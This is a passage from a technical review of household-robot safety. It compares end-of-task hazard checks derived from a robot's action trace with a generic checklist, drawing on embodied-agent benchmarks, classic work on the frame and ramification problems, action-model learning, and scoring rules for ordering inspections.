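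| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.4% | 82.7% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |
| InternVL3-78B | 81.8% | 77.0% | 82.5% |

The exact conditions helped most where recall had been low. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already had the highest recall, scored 1.5 percentage points lower, but this drop is probably not meaningful. The proprietary models' success rates are all multiples of 1.25%, which suggests that these models ran on only 80 of the tasks, so the drop may reflect only one or two hazards.

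Even with the exact conditions, Gemini 2.5 Pro left about one in ten of these hazards unresolved, so a perfect list doesn't guarantee that the robot will act on it. Part of the reason may be that the model completed fewer tasks with this prompt (66.3% instead of 78.8%), and a robot that gets stuck halfway through cooking may leave the stove on.

The exact conditions helped much more with pre-cautions, raising GPT-4o's recall from 16.7% to 94.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 30.3% to 100%. So without those conditions, the models were fairly good at cleaning up after their own actions but rarely detected that a plate was dirty before putting food on it.

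Lu and colleagues suggest an explanation. In a separate experiment, they gave the models a written description of the initial scene, which helped more with pre-cautions than with post-cautions. They think this is probably because a model can work out post-cautions from its written action history. If the history contains "turn on stove" but not "turn off stove", the model can infer that something is left to do without seeing the stove.

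Derived checks rely on the same reasoning, but Lu and colleagues didn't test it. Their models had the action history in every setting, so nobody knows how much worse they would do without it. The history is also more reliable in their benchmark than in a real kitchen, because each action in the benchmark has a single predictable result. The benchmark can't represent a gripper slipping on the tap, as in the pasta example.

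### How Just-In-Time Memory works

Sima and colleagues come closer to testing derived checks on the same benchmark. Their system, Just-In-Time Memory, keeps a record of the home, compares it with hazard rules and reminds the robot of anything that needs attention. It works in six steps:

1. Before the first action, a vision model looks at images from around the room and builds a graph of the objects. Each object has tags, such as "heat source" or "storage", and may have any of eight states, including open, hot, wet and switched on. Links between objects show what is inside, on top of or next to what.
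2. The planner, which is a separate model, chooses an action and predicts the one after it.
3. After the action, the vision model compares the new images with the part of the graph around the objects involved, and writes a small update. If the robot has moved a plate from a cabinet to the countertop, the update removes inside(plate, cabinet) and adds ontop(plate, countertop). It may also record that the plate looks dusty. If the vision model can't tell whether something has changed, it keeps the old state.
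4. The software compares the graph with 20 rules. Fourteen of them are about actions that would be dangerous in the current state, and six are about states that must not remain at the end. For example, one of the six matches any open storage unit and requires the robot to shut it before declaring itself done.
5. When a rule matches, the software adds instructions to the planner's prompt that explain how and when to deal with the hazard, along with an example of a previous success.
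6. After the task, the software goes back through the saved graphs to see whether the robot met each condition in time. Once it has collected three successes or three failures for a rule, the model revises the instructions.

The revisions mainly improve timing. In one task, the robot had to take a peach out of the fridge and put it on a dirty plate. The early instructions required it to shut the fridge as soon as possible, so it opened and shut the fridge, wiped the plate and then had to reopen the fridge for the peach. With the revised instructions, it took out the peach before shutting the door. The early instructions could also make the robot turn off a tap before the cup was full. A check at the end of the task avoids both problems, because by then the robot no longer needs the fridge or the tap.

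The graph updates are much like entries in an effect trace, and the six rules about the final state are hazard rules. If the robot opens a cabinet and leaves it open, the system produces what is essentially a derived check.

### Results against safety tips

Sima and colleagues compared their system with a basic prompt and with safety tips. The tips follow the method of Lu and colleagues: a model writes them in advance, and the planner considers them before each action. Post-caution recall was:

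| Planner | Basic prompt | Safety tips | Just-In-Time Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.2% | 61.1% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 76.0% | 63.8% | 94.1% |
| GPT-4o | 72.0% | 72.3% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.7% | 77.2% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.3% | 81.3% | Not tested |

With GPT-4o, the robot failed to meet 27.7% of triggered post-cautions when using tips and 3.2% when using the memory system. The small Qwen model with memory did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with tips. Models released since then may need less help.

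The improvement did not lower task completion. Qwen3-VL-8B completed 69.3% of tasks with the basic prompt, 57.6% with tips and 71.3% with memory.

Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences don't mean much. GPT-4o with safety tips scored 72.3% here but 79.4% in the original IS-Bench experiments, with nominally the same method. The memory system's lead of 24 to 31 percentage points over the tips is too large to explain by variation between runs.

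The lead may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks. In another experiment, Sima and colleagues let the system refine its instructions on 60 tasks and then tested it on 90 others, where Qwen3-VL-8B's post-caution recall was 80.5%. They don't give a score for safety tips on the same tasks.

### Which parts of the system helped

Sima and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the system, using Qwen3-VL-8B as the planner:

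| Version | Post-caution recall |
|---|---|
| Planner describes the scene before each action | 42.8% |
| Basic prompt | 46.2% |
| Matching rules, without instructions or examples | 55.4% |
| State graph alone | 57.5% |
| Safety tips | 61.1% |
| Full system, but with the graph rebuilt at every step | 72.3% |
| Full system, but with rules chosen by similarity to the scene | 76.0% |
| Full system | 89.4% |

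The graph's record of the home is not much use by itself. With only the graph in its prompt, the planner did slightly worse than with safety tips. It often left hazards unresolved after achieving the main goal, even though the graph listed them.

Adding a bare rule to the prompt when it matched the graph didn't work well either. This is a concern for derived checks, because a matching rule is very similar to one. However, the rule appeared in the middle of the task, so the planner had to work out both when and how to act on it. A derived check comes at the end of the task, when the robot has nothing else to do. The result still suggests that the robot needs a remedy with each check, which fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that written remedies helped their agent fix more incidents.

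Rebuilding the graph from new images at every step reduced recall from 89.4% to 72.3%. A running tap disappeared from the rebuilt graph when it was out of view, whereas the normal graph kept it. This is a good argument for keeping a record, though not all of the 17-point difference is due to memory. The vision model also made more mistakes, because describing the whole scene is harder than updating a small part of it. A robot with a generic checklist also wouldn't rely on what was in view, because it would go to the sink and look at the tap.

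The version that chose rules by similarity probably comes closest to comparing the two lists. The software wrote a general description of the scene and picked the two rules whose wording was most similar to it. The planner then got the same kind of instructions as in the full system. Recall was 76.0% with this method and 89.4% when the software matched rules against the recorded state of the objects. But a generic checklist would include all 20 rules, so it might have done better than 76.0%.

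### Why the comparison favours derived checks

Besides the effects of the robot's actions, the graph includes other things the vision model has seen, such as a rag that was already on the floor when the robot arrived. These observations probably explain little of the result, because the robot's own actions trigger every post-caution in IS-Bench. An accurate trace of those actions would have contained the relevant changes too. It might also have been more reliable than the graph, since Sima and colleagues acknowledge that their vision model sometimes misses small or hidden objects.

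Every planner in these experiments, including those with safety tips, had access to its action history. The results therefore compare a plain list of past actions with a record that software had organised and checked against rules. They don't show how well safety tips would work for a robot with no record of its past actions.

The memory system's rules may also have been close to the marking scheme for IS-Bench. GPT-4o turned 20 general safety principles into the rules, and people spent about an hour checking them. The rules cover about 80% of the risks in IS-Bench, and several, such as shutting storage units and keeping chemicals away from food, closely match the benchmark's own principles. Xiaoya Lu is an author of both papers. The planners with safety tips had to rely on whatever hazards a model identified. A fairer test would give these planners the same 20 principles as a fixed checklist.

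Both methods also guide the robot while it works, and neither includes a final inspection. If the stove is still on, the score doesn't show whether the robot never considered the stove or ignored a reminder about it. Going to look at the stove at the end might catch both mistakes.

The most serious limitation is that many hazards never count. Of the eight hazards in the pasta example, IS-Bench could score only the burner, the cupboard and the drawer:

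- The tap would count if the robot had forgotten to turn it off, but not if the gripper had slipped.
- The benchmark has no formal test for a knife left out, a wet floor or water under a toaster.
- No action by the robot triggers a condition about the iron, because a resident left it on.

The derived checks catch all three of the hazards that count, while the generic checklist catches only the burner. IS-Bench would therefore score the two lists three to one, even though each catches five hazards.

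Sima and colleagues narrowed the range a little further by leaving out 11 of the 161 scenarios because of simulator problems, such as invisible objects. Two of the excluded scenarios involved cleaning a floor, which can easily leave water behind.

### Hazards in the final state

In *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that the models they tested broke rules about dangerous final states much more often than rules about dangerous actions, which confirms that the end of a task deserves attention. Their benchmark, SafePlan-Bench, gives models 2,027 household tasks as text. In one example, a robot told to "cook some food" leaves the stove on and the freezer and a cabinet open, much like the robot in the pasta example.

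Their software finds such hazards by checking the properties of objects in the final state, without considering how they got that way. This amounts to a generic checklist with perfect perception. Lu and colleagues object to judging safety from the final state alone, partly because the final state can't identify the cause of a problem. After a fire, for example, it wouldn't show whether the robot had failed to move something flammable or had left the burner on. An effect trace would help distinguish the two.

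Huang and colleagues also tested whether general safety instructions help. People judged the plans that GPT-4 wrote with two planning methods, on tasks from two existing benchmarks:

| Planning method and benchmark | Unsafe plans | Unsafe plans with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt, VirtualHome | 16.3% | 11.6% |
| Examples in the prompt, Behavior-1K | 19.8% | 15.5% |
| LLM-Planner, VirtualHome | 15.5% | 14.3% |
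| LLM-Planner, Behavior-1K | 15.9% | 14.3% |

The instructions prevented less than a third of the unsafe plans in every case. GPT-4's average confidence in the actions of its unsafe plans was about 90%, so a robot can't rely on low confidence to decide when an inspection is necessary. These results are for an old model and concern advice during planning. A general list might be more useful if the robot went through the items one by one at the end of the task.

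*SPOC* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compared stated and unstated safety requirements. Some requirements have a deadline, such as turning off a tap within three steps. The simulated robot has one arm and can go only to objects it has already seen. The benchmark has just 25 tasks, five for each of five types of hazard, and the models attempted them three times.

The best model, o4-mini, succeeded without breaking a safety requirement in 28% of runs when the instructions stated the requirements, but in only 1.3% (one run in 75) when they didn't. GPT-5 mini did so in 24% of runs with stated requirements and in none without them. Another prompting method, which had GPT-5 mini track the state of the world as it worked, raised its score without stated requirements to only 2.7%. As with the graph in Just-In-Time Memory, a record of the state helped little without rules about what is dangerous.

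But these percentages are a poor measure of how many hazards were left at the end. The models also failed most of the ordinary chores, and o4-mini achieved at most 44% of the subgoals. A robot that turns the tap off after four steps instead of three also fails, although it leaves no hazard behind.

### Hazards that were already there

*SafetyALFRED* covers the hazards that IS-Bench leaves out. It places hazards in simulated kitchens before the robot starts work, such as a phone in the sink where the robot is about to wash a knife. Like the iron in the pasta example, these hazards would be missing from an effect trace at first.

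They tested 11 models in two roles. As a safety inspector, the model had to say what was dangerous in the scene. As a robot, it had to choose the next action and deal with any hazard before continuing its task. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in both roles, although it saw only 100 examples because of the cost:

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro received | Hazards recognised as an inspector | Hazards dealt with as a robot |
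|---|---|---|
| Images only | 52.5% | 33.1% |
| Images and a written description of the objects | 92.5% | 60.1% |

The difference between the roles depended on the type of hazard. With the written description, Gemini recognised and dealt with every fire hazard. It recognised 76.5% of fall and trip hazards but dealt with only 11.8%. Across the models, most of the wrong actions were attempts to continue the task.

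This supports a separate inspection at the end, when the robot has no task left to do. The researchers tried something similar by giving the robot a separate inspector's findings. Overall, this raised the share of hazards that Qwen3-VL-32B dealt with from 19.7% to 32.5%. The share rose from 0.7% to 71.1% for misused appliances but fell from 71.2% to 43.7% for fire hazards.

*SafetyALFRED* can't show which list catches more lingering hazards. The models had neither list, and they chose actions for recordings of correct runs, so their choices didn't affect the final state of the kitchen.

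### False alarms

Post-caution recall doesn't count false alarms, but they matter if a robot must report its findings to a resident. In *SafetyALFRED*, nearly all the models reported hazards in more than half of the scenes where the researchers hadn't placed any. An open-ended inspection by such a model would produce many useless warnings.

*EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon et al., 2026) found the same problem with models that judge whether an action is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 83.3% of harmless situations as risky. However, some of these situations would be worth reporting at the end of a task, because they contain a hazard that the proposed action doesn't set off. For example, a power strip may be under a plant while the robot does something other than water the plant. It would be a mistake to warn the robot about its action, but still reasonable to tell a resident about the power strip.

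Choi and colleagues also ran their safety models on IS-Bench, but only on tasks with pre-cautions, so they have no results for hazards left at the end of a task. They acknowledge that their method can miss a lit stove outside the camera's view. A list derived from the recorded effects of the robot's actions would send it to look at the stove if the robot had lit it, and the checklist would do so if it included the stove.

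## Effects the planner never modelled

The effect trace of the pasta dinner doesn't include the water on the floor or under the toaster, so the robot goes on treating both places as dry. It does so because planners have assumed since the earliest robots that an action changes only what its description mentions.

### The assumption that everything else stays the same

Listing everything that each action leaves unchanged could take n × m statements for n actions and m facts about the home. The pasta dinner has twelve actions, so in a home with 10,000 objects, one fact per object would require up to 120,000 statements, such as "opening the drawer doesn't move the sofa". Researchers call this the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying what an action does not affect.

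In *STRIPS, a retrospective* (1993), Fikes and Nilsson describe how they got around the frame problem when they created the STRIPS planner. Logicians had not yet developed theories of default reasoning, and the two wanted a planner that worked, so they adopted a shortcut that later became known as the "STRIPS assumption". By 1993 they considered this solution "vague and flawed".

STRIPS treated every action as instantaneous, but a pan keeps heating after the robot lets go of the knob.

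PLANEX, the program that supervised their robot, would not have detected a spill, because it tested only the facts that the rest of the plan needed, and cooking pasta does not require a dry floor.

### Indirect effects

Some of the changes that an action's description leaves out are consequences of the changes it includes. *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997) gives a deliberately absurd example, in which the description of flipping a switch covers only the change to the switch. When someone flips it, a light goes off, and another person walks into a chair in the dark. The chair falls into a television, the television implodes, and the fire alarm goes off.

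Ginsberg and Smith pointed out in *Reasoning about action. I* (1988) that it is not always reasonable to list every consequence of an action. Reasoning correctly with such incomplete descriptions is the ramification problem, which Weld and Etzioni avoided by requiring complete ones. Winslett (1988), in *Reasoning about Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, describes it as the counterpart of the frame problem. The ramification problem is to work out which facts must change after an action, while the frame problem is to work out which stay true.

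Winslett's example is a household robot that moves things around a living room with two ventilation ducts in the floor, one of them under a newspaper. If the robot puts the television on the other duct, the rules allow two outcomes. Either both ducts are blocked and the room becomes stuffy, or the newspaper flies off its duct and the room stays fresh. Winslett's method keeps both possibilities unless the designer specifies which kind of change is less likely. A robot that reasoned this way would have to check the air as well as look for the newspaper.

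Thielscher calculates that the number of action descriptions can grow exponentially if they have to include every indirect effect. Suppose a switch belongs to n circuits, each with a second switch and a bulb of its own. Describing every possible result of flipping the shared switch takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ separate descriptions, or 2,048 for ten circuits. Adding one more dependency to the home could mean rewriting all of them.

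Thielscher instead keeps the descriptions short and adds causal rules, such as this one for a light that is on exactly when two switches are closed:

sw₁ causes light if sw₂

The planner first applies the action's direct effects, then applies the causal rules one at a time until the state no longer contradicts the known facts about the home. If someone closes the first switch while the second is already closed, the statement "the light is on exactly when both switches are closed" allows either the light to come on or the second switch to spring open. The causal rule excludes the second outcome because it runs only from the switches to the light.

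The lamp whose cord has caught on a pitcher is a more realistic case. A causal rule for it could be:

moved(lamp) causes fallen(pitcher) if looped(cord, pitcher)

With this rule, the robot would add fallen(pitcher) to its trace when it moved the lamp, and a hazard rule about broken glass would produce a check. But the rule applies only if the robot knows where the cord is. Tsai and colleagues use the example to distinguish overlooking the cord from noticing it but failing to predict or prevent the fall. If the robot can't see whether the cord passes through the handle, they want it to look from another side or ask the user before it moves the lamp.

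A proposed test, not yet run, would use pairs of scenes in which the request, the lamp and the pitcher stay the same and only the cord differs. The proposal cites 30 trials of a navigation system on a four-legged robot, in which the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the situation or putting a safety boundary in the wrong place, and none came from violating a correct boundary. This suggests that noticing the cord may be harder than acting on it.

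### Conditional effects

When a robot carries a dry sponge from the sink to the table, only the sponge's location changes, but a wet sponge also drips on the floor. Planning languages can express effects that depend on a condition, such as a towel burning only if the burner is on, but somebody has to think of the condition first.

The same pouring action can cause a spill in one case and not in another, for instance because the target container is too small or its mouth is too narrow. *Robot Pouring* (Maldonado, Krumme and colleagues, 2025) simulates a robot pouring from one container into another, with many combinations of fullness and container shape. It uses a causal model to work out which factor caused a spill and how the robot should change it.

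In the pasta example's action model, action 4 makes full(pot) true regardless of how wide the pot is or how hard the tap runs. If the designer had added the condition "if the tap is fully open, the floor may get wet", the trace could have produced a check for the floor.

### Delayed effects

Thielscher suggests an informal test for whether a consequence belongs to an action or comes later. A single step should cover everything that happens until someone has a chance to intervene. Someone could catch a chair as it falls, so the fall may deserve its own step. By this test, a fire that starts minutes after the robot lights a burner is a delayed effect, and the robot can stop work before the fire starts.

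HomeLoop, the simulated house of ElMallah and colleagues, includes hazards of this kind. Each of its 20 tasks starts with an alert from a device or a message from a resident. The model under test can then read sensors, look through house cameras, operate appliances or send the robot. Every action takes simulated time, and hazards continue to develop during it. (The clock stops while the model is thinking, so a slow internet connection doesn't affect the result.)

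The temperature of a pan on a lit burner follows a standard heating curve. If T₀ is the starting temperature, E the temperature at which the contents would eventually settle, and t the time in seconds, then:

T(t) = E − (E − T₀)e^(−t/250)

The pan covers 63% of the distance to E in the first 250 seconds. It reaches an ignition temperature F after:

t = 250 × ln((E − T₀)/(E − F))

Suppose that oil starts at 20 °C, would settle at 450 °C and ignites at 370 °C (all invented temperatures), and that it catches fire after seven minutes. After one minute it has reached only about 112 °C, so a robot that inspects the pan at that point and stops work will see nothing wrong.

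In the simulation, switching off the burner before ignition makes the pan cool. After ignition, the pan burns until the end of the episode, even with the burner off. The derived check "Is the burner off?" is therefore reliable only before ignition. A robot that reaches the stove later can turn off the burner and pass the check while the pan still burns. In HomeLoop's heating-pan task, the fire starts 170 seconds after the smoke alarm. Delay matters sooner with a leak, which adds 40 litres a minute for as long as the water main is open.

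Derived checks can deal with the pan hazard because its cause, on(burner), is in the trace and matches a hazard rule. They don't help when the cause looks harmless. For example, a robot might finish its work after putting a bag of frozen peas on the counter, which no reasonable hazard rule forbids. An hour later, the peas have thawed and water is dripping on the floor.

### Accidental effects

A planner's description of "put the pot on the burner" doesn't include the path of the arm, so it is the same whether the robot's elbow clears a glass by ten centimetres or knocks it off the counter.

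*RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available figures on how often robots disturb things. Its ten tasks take place in simulated kitchens, and each requires the robot to discover something by handling objects. In one task, it must lift or tilt mugs to read labels on their undersides. In another, it puts a ball on a wobbly stand and watches which way the ball rolls. Six models attempted each task 50 times. The most successful, Gemini 4 Argon, completed 23.8% of its runs.

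For three of the models, the researchers traced each unmet requirement of a failed run back to the first mistake that the robot didn't repair:

| Cause of failure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence, such as a drawer never opened | 39% | 38% | 41% |
| Wrong decision | 25% | 34% | 29% |
| Failed action, such as a missed grasp | 23% | 21% | 19% |
| Side effect | 13% | 7% | 12% |

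A side effect here means that an action worked but disturbed an object or condition the task needed, and the robot didn't put it right. In about two thirds of these cases, an object fell to the floor. For example, some mugs contained balls, which rolled out when the robot tilted the mug. Each scene included an empty bowl to hold the balls, but the models used it in only two to eight of the 50 runs of the mug task, and never in the task with the stand. Of the balls that left their mug or stand, only a third were back in place at the end.

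The percentages in the table are shares of failures. Since the three models failed 384, 431 and 439 of their 500 runs, side effects account for roughly 6% to 11% of all runs. The rate of disturbances was probably higher, because Liu and colleagues ignore effects on anything the task didn't need, such as a splash on the floor or an unrelated broken glass. They also classify an object that slips from the gripper as a failed action rather than a side effect. However, these tasks involve far more tilting and rummaging than most chores, so the figures can't be applied directly to a home.

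Not all of these side effects are accidents. Emptying a mug is a workable way to read its label, and Liu and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether an effect came from a collision or was a consequence the model failed to predict. For an end-of-task check, the cause matters less than where the objects end up. If most of them are on the floor, a single checklist question about the floor could find many accidents that no action model predicts.

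### What slips past both lists

The robot caused seven of the eight hazards in the pasta example. They can be sorted by whether the action model contains the effect behind them and whether the checklist has a question about them:

| | On the checklist | Not on the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| **In the action model** | Burner on, knife on the counter, tap still running | Cupboard door open, drawer open |
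| **Not in the action model** | Water on the floor | Water under the toaster |

The derived checks cover the top row, which includes the tap because action 3 turns it on in the model. The checklist covers the left column. Neither the derived checks nor the checklist covers the water under the toaster.

This hazard is hard to anticipate because it depends on two objects that are unrelated in the task. The robot never touches the toaster, and the recipe doesn't mention it. There are too many pairs of objects for a designer to consider each one. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for household robots, uses scenes with 96 objects on average, and a scene of that size has 4,560 pairs.

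The two lists are also more likely to have the same gaps if they have the same author. A designer who doesn't think of a pot boiling over will leave it out of the action model and won't write a checklist question about it either. Suppose each list omits a certain kind of hazard 20% of the time. Both will omit it 4% of the time if the omissions are independent, but 20% of the time if they always coincide, in which case the second list adds nothing.

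The same applies if a language model writes both, much as GPT-4o drafted both the IS-Bench principles and the rules for Just-In-Time Memory.

Using two different language models may not help much. Farag and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 to rate the severity of 41 causes of household hazards, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.94. This suggests that the models rate household dangers similarly, though it doesn't show whether they would omit the same ones from a checklist. A checklist based on injury records and an action model based on observations of real robots would probably have fewer gaps in common, because neither relies only on what an author can imagine.

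Simulators' action models and the benchmarks used to test checklists can have the same gaps even when different people wrote them. Liquids, for example, tend to be missing from both because they are hard to simulate.

### Learning effects by trying things out

A robot could fill the gaps in its action model by experimenting. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes a method for this called OHCAM. In its example, a robot wipes a stained plate. Wiping makes the plate worse if the sponge is dirty, and knocks off a soda can if there is one on the plate.

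At the start, the robot knows which actions it can perform and which predicates exist, but not what the actions do. For each action and predicate, it considers three simple hypotheses: the action has no effect on the predicate, always makes it true, or always makes it false. It adds conditions only when its observations contradict these. Each hypothesis h gets a score:

L(h) = c × log α + e × log ε

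Here c is the number of conditions in the hypothesis and e is the number of times it predicted the wrong result. The constants α and ε lie between 0 and 1, so both logarithms are negative and each extra condition or wrong prediction lowers the score. A wrong prediction doesn't rule a hypothesis out, because the robot may have misread the scene.

Suppose the robot carries a sponge across the floor ten times. The sponge is wet on four of these trips, and the floor is wet after exactly those four. With α = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and natural logarithms, the scores are:

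| Hypothesis | Conditions | Wrong predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a sponge never wets the floor | 0 | 4 | −9.2 |
| Carrying a sponge always wets the floor | 0 | 6 | −13.8 |
| It wets the floor if the sponge is wet | 1 | 0 | −0.7 |

The robot adopts the third hypothesis, and from then on a trip with a wet sponge adds wet(floor) to the trace. To learn quickly, the robot chooses the actions for which its best hypotheses' predictions differ most. For example, it would try another wet sponge before a tenth dry one.

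OHCAM can also learn an action's effects on objects the action doesn't name, like the soda can, as long as they are related to an object it does name, as in on(can, plate). In tests on six standard planning problems, robots with the learned models solved substantially more tasks than robots using earlier learning methods, even when some observations were wrong. Jewett and colleagues also tried OHCAM on two tasks with a real robot arm.

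Recording the effects of actions is a promising way for a robot to learn that wet sponges drip, but it wouldn't find every unmodelled effect. The predicates have to exist in advance, so a robot without a predicate for "wet" can't learn that anything gets wet. In the toaster example, the robot also has to see the water and have a recorded relationship between the pot and the toaster, such as next_to.

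The method compares the states just before and just after an action, so it would also miss the thawing peas. It assumes that the same action in the same circumstances always has the same result. If filling a pot splashes the floor in one of ten trials for no visible reason, the rule that filling never wets the floor is wrong once, while the rule that it always does is wrong nine times. Unless some other condition happens to match when the splash occurs, the robot will treat the splash as a misreading and conclude that filling a pot is safe.

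A robot learns most about accidents from actions that may cause them, so it would be better to use a simulator or plastic cups to find out what happens to objects near the edge of a table. In a simulator, though, the robot can learn only about the effects that the simulator reproduces.

### Monitors that learn what success looks like

Another approach is to learn from recordings. *ConditionNET* (Sliwowski and Lee, 2025) trained a model to look at a camera image and the name of an action, and decide whether the image shows the situation before the action, the situation after it, or neither. If the image doesn't match the phase the robot should be in, the software reports an anomaly. Part of the training data came from 406 successful and 138 failed demonstrations of tasks such as pouring drinks and cleaning a counter. With 30 million parameters, the model is fast enough to check every camera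 frame.

Sliwowski and Lee point out that people who pour juice check afterwards that the juice is in the cup and that nothing has spilled. Their monitor could learn to do the same if the recordings include spills and label them as failures. But it has no general ability to detect side effects, and part of its design makes them harder to detect. The first stage of the model represents the whole scene, and the second picks out what is relevant to the action. For example, when the robot puts a spatula on a cutting board, the second stage should ignore broccoli on the table. A model trained this way will probably also ignore a spill next to the broccoli.

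The monitor also pauses during the main part of an action, because images of a robot in the middle of pouring or wiping are ambiguous. The splash in the pasta example happens during this pause. The water would still be on the floor afterwards, but only a camera pointing at the floor would show it.

*EffectWAM* (2026) describes a robot policy that, as it chooses its movements, predicts the difference between the current camera image and a later one. In principle, a robot could compare the predicted change with the observed one and treat any large difference as a possible unmodelled effect. This has an advantage over predicates because the robot wouldn't need a name for the change. But a policy that has learned from many messy recordings may predict the splash correctly, and the comparison would then miss it.

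Comparing images of the whole kitchen before and after the task requires no model of effects, but it picks up every harmless change and can't show what is under the toaster.

What a monitor can record depends on its labels as well as its camera. HomeLoop's perception service labels objects and people's postures, but not fire, smoke or water, which are visible only in the images. When ElMallah and colleagues removed the images and left the labels, the best model passed 9 of the 20 tasks instead of 12. A robot that builds its trace from such labels would record the pot, the floor and the toaster, but not the water.

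### Asking a model what else might happen

The simplest remedy is to ask a language model what else each action in the trace might have changed. For action 12, most people would think of the pot boiling over, and a capable model probably would too. The robot could then add the possible effect wet(counter) to the trace and check whether the counter around the hob is dry. If it found water there and followed it, it would reach the toaster.

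Farag and colleagues tested something related. They gave nine models a written description of a household scene and an action, and asked whether the action was safe. Half of the 1,000 examples were dangerous. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Dangerous actions recognised | Safe actions recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% | 84.0% |
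| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 93.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.2% | 88.6% |

The best models missed very few unmodelled effects but raised many false alarms. In the pasta dinner, two of the twelve actions had such effects. A model that flagged both and had Gemini 3 Pro's error rate on the other ten would raise about two false alarms. That is acceptable for an end-of-task check, since each false alarm requires only an extra look.

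The same models did much worse when they had to write a whole plan for a scene with about 12 potential hazards, around seven of which arose after the task was complete. Gemini 3 Pro completed 78.2% of these tasks safely, and every other model scored below 65%. This is a reason to ask about each action separately instead of relying on the planner to track every side effect.

However, the test of single actions was easier than the question the robot needs answered. Every danger in the test has one of 41 causes that the researchers defined in advance, and the scene descriptions state the relevant properties, such as whether a spoon is metal. The models only had to judge a given combination. Listing effects from scratch is harder, and even the best model in Son and colleagues' 2025 test did it unreliably.

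Open-ended questions also make the list of checks grow quickly. If the model suggests three possible side effects for each of the twelve actions, the robot has 36 more questions to answer, which adds nine minutes to the inspection at 15 seconds each. Many will concern the same places, since anything that spills, drips or falls in a kitchen tends to end up on the counter or the floor. The robot can answer most of them at once by looking carefully at both, as long as it also lifts objects that hide part of the counter, such as the toaster.

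## Combining the two lists when inspection time is limited

The derived checks and the generic checklist miss different hazards, so a robot with enough time should use both. It has to remove the duplicates and then, if it can't finish the combined list, decide what to check first.

### Merging the lists

Two questions are duplicates if a full answer to one also answers the other. "Is the hob off?" covers the burner that the robot lit, so the robot can drop the derived question "Is the burner off?" It should keep the broader question, which also covers a burner lit by mistake. It should also keep the derived check's information about which burner to look at first and how to turn it off.

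The pasta dinner has five derived checks and eight checklist questions. Three of them overlap, which leaves 5 + 8 − 3 = 10:

| Check | Source | Hazard it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Is the hob off? | Both | Burner on |
| Are the taps off? | Both | Tap still running |
| Are the knives put away? | Both | Knife on the counter |
| Is the cupboard shut? | Trace | Cupboard door open |
| Is the drawer shut? | Trace | Drawer open |
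| Is the floor dry? | Checklist | Water on the floor |
| Are irons and heaters off? | Checklist | Iron on |
| Is the fridge shut? | Checklist | None |
| Are the outside doors locked? | Checklist | None |
| Are the walkways clear? | Checklist | None |

If the robot answers all ten questions correctly, it catches seven of the eight hazards and misses only the water under the toaster. At 15 seconds per question, the inspection takes two and a half minutes, 30 seconds longer than the checklist alone. If 2% of checks raise a false alarm, the chance of at least one rises from 15% to 18%.

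When merging the lists, it is better to keep a separate entry for each object. In one inspection task, Wei and colleagues tell the robot to make sure that "all switches are off and all containers are closed". In the pasta example, that would cover the hob, the iron, the cupboard, the drawer and the fridge. A robot that stored it as a single entry couldn't record that it had checked the hob but not the iron.

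### What to check first

A simple rule is to give each check a score and start with the highest:

score = (p × s × d) / t

Here p is the chance that the hazard is present, s is its severity (the harm it does per unit of time), d is the chance that the check detects it if it is there, and t is the time the check takes.

Comparing two checks, A and B, shows why this works. If the robot does A first, the hazard B checks for lasts longer by t_A, the time A takes. This adds an expected harm of p_B × s_B × d_B × t_A. If it does B first, the added harm is p_A × s_A × d_A × t_B. Doing A first adds less harm exactly when A has the higher score. Hazards that a check fails to detect don't affect the order, because they remain in either order.

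Cohen, Zhao and Swami (2014) proved in *Optimal Index Policies for Anomaly Localization in Resource-Constrained Cyber Systems* that a rule of this form minimises the expected cost of faults in a computer network. Their formula has no d because they require every test to be reliable. For a machine with a single broken part, *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) gives a simpler version of the rule, in which the parts are tested in increasing order of cost divided by probability.

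Cohen and colleagues assume in their proof that faults are independent and that each does harm at a constant rate. The second assumption fails for a pan of oil left heating, which does no harm for several minutes and then catches fire. Such a hazard needs an inspection deadline as well as a score.

The table below applies the rule to five checks from the pasta dinner. The inputs are invented, and severity ranges from 0 to 100.

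| Check | Severity | Chance of detection | Seconds | Chance present, without trace | Score | Chance present, with trace | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taps off | 30 | 90% | 10 | 5% | 0.14 | 10% | 0.27 |
| Floor dry | 40 | 60% | 20 | 10% | 0.12 | 10% | 0.12 |
| Hob off | 100 | 90% | 10 | 1% | 0.09 | 95% | 8.55 |
| Iron off | 100 | 90% | 30 | 2% | 0.06 | 2% | 0.06 |
| Drawer shut | 2 | 90% | 5 | 10% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.34 |

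Without the trace, the robot would check the taps first and the hob third. The trace shows that the robot lit the burner and has no entry for turning it off. This raises the chance that the burner is on from 1% to 95% and puts the hob first by a wide margin. The drawer moves from last to second because, although it is nearly harmless, it is almost certainly open and takes only five seconds to check.

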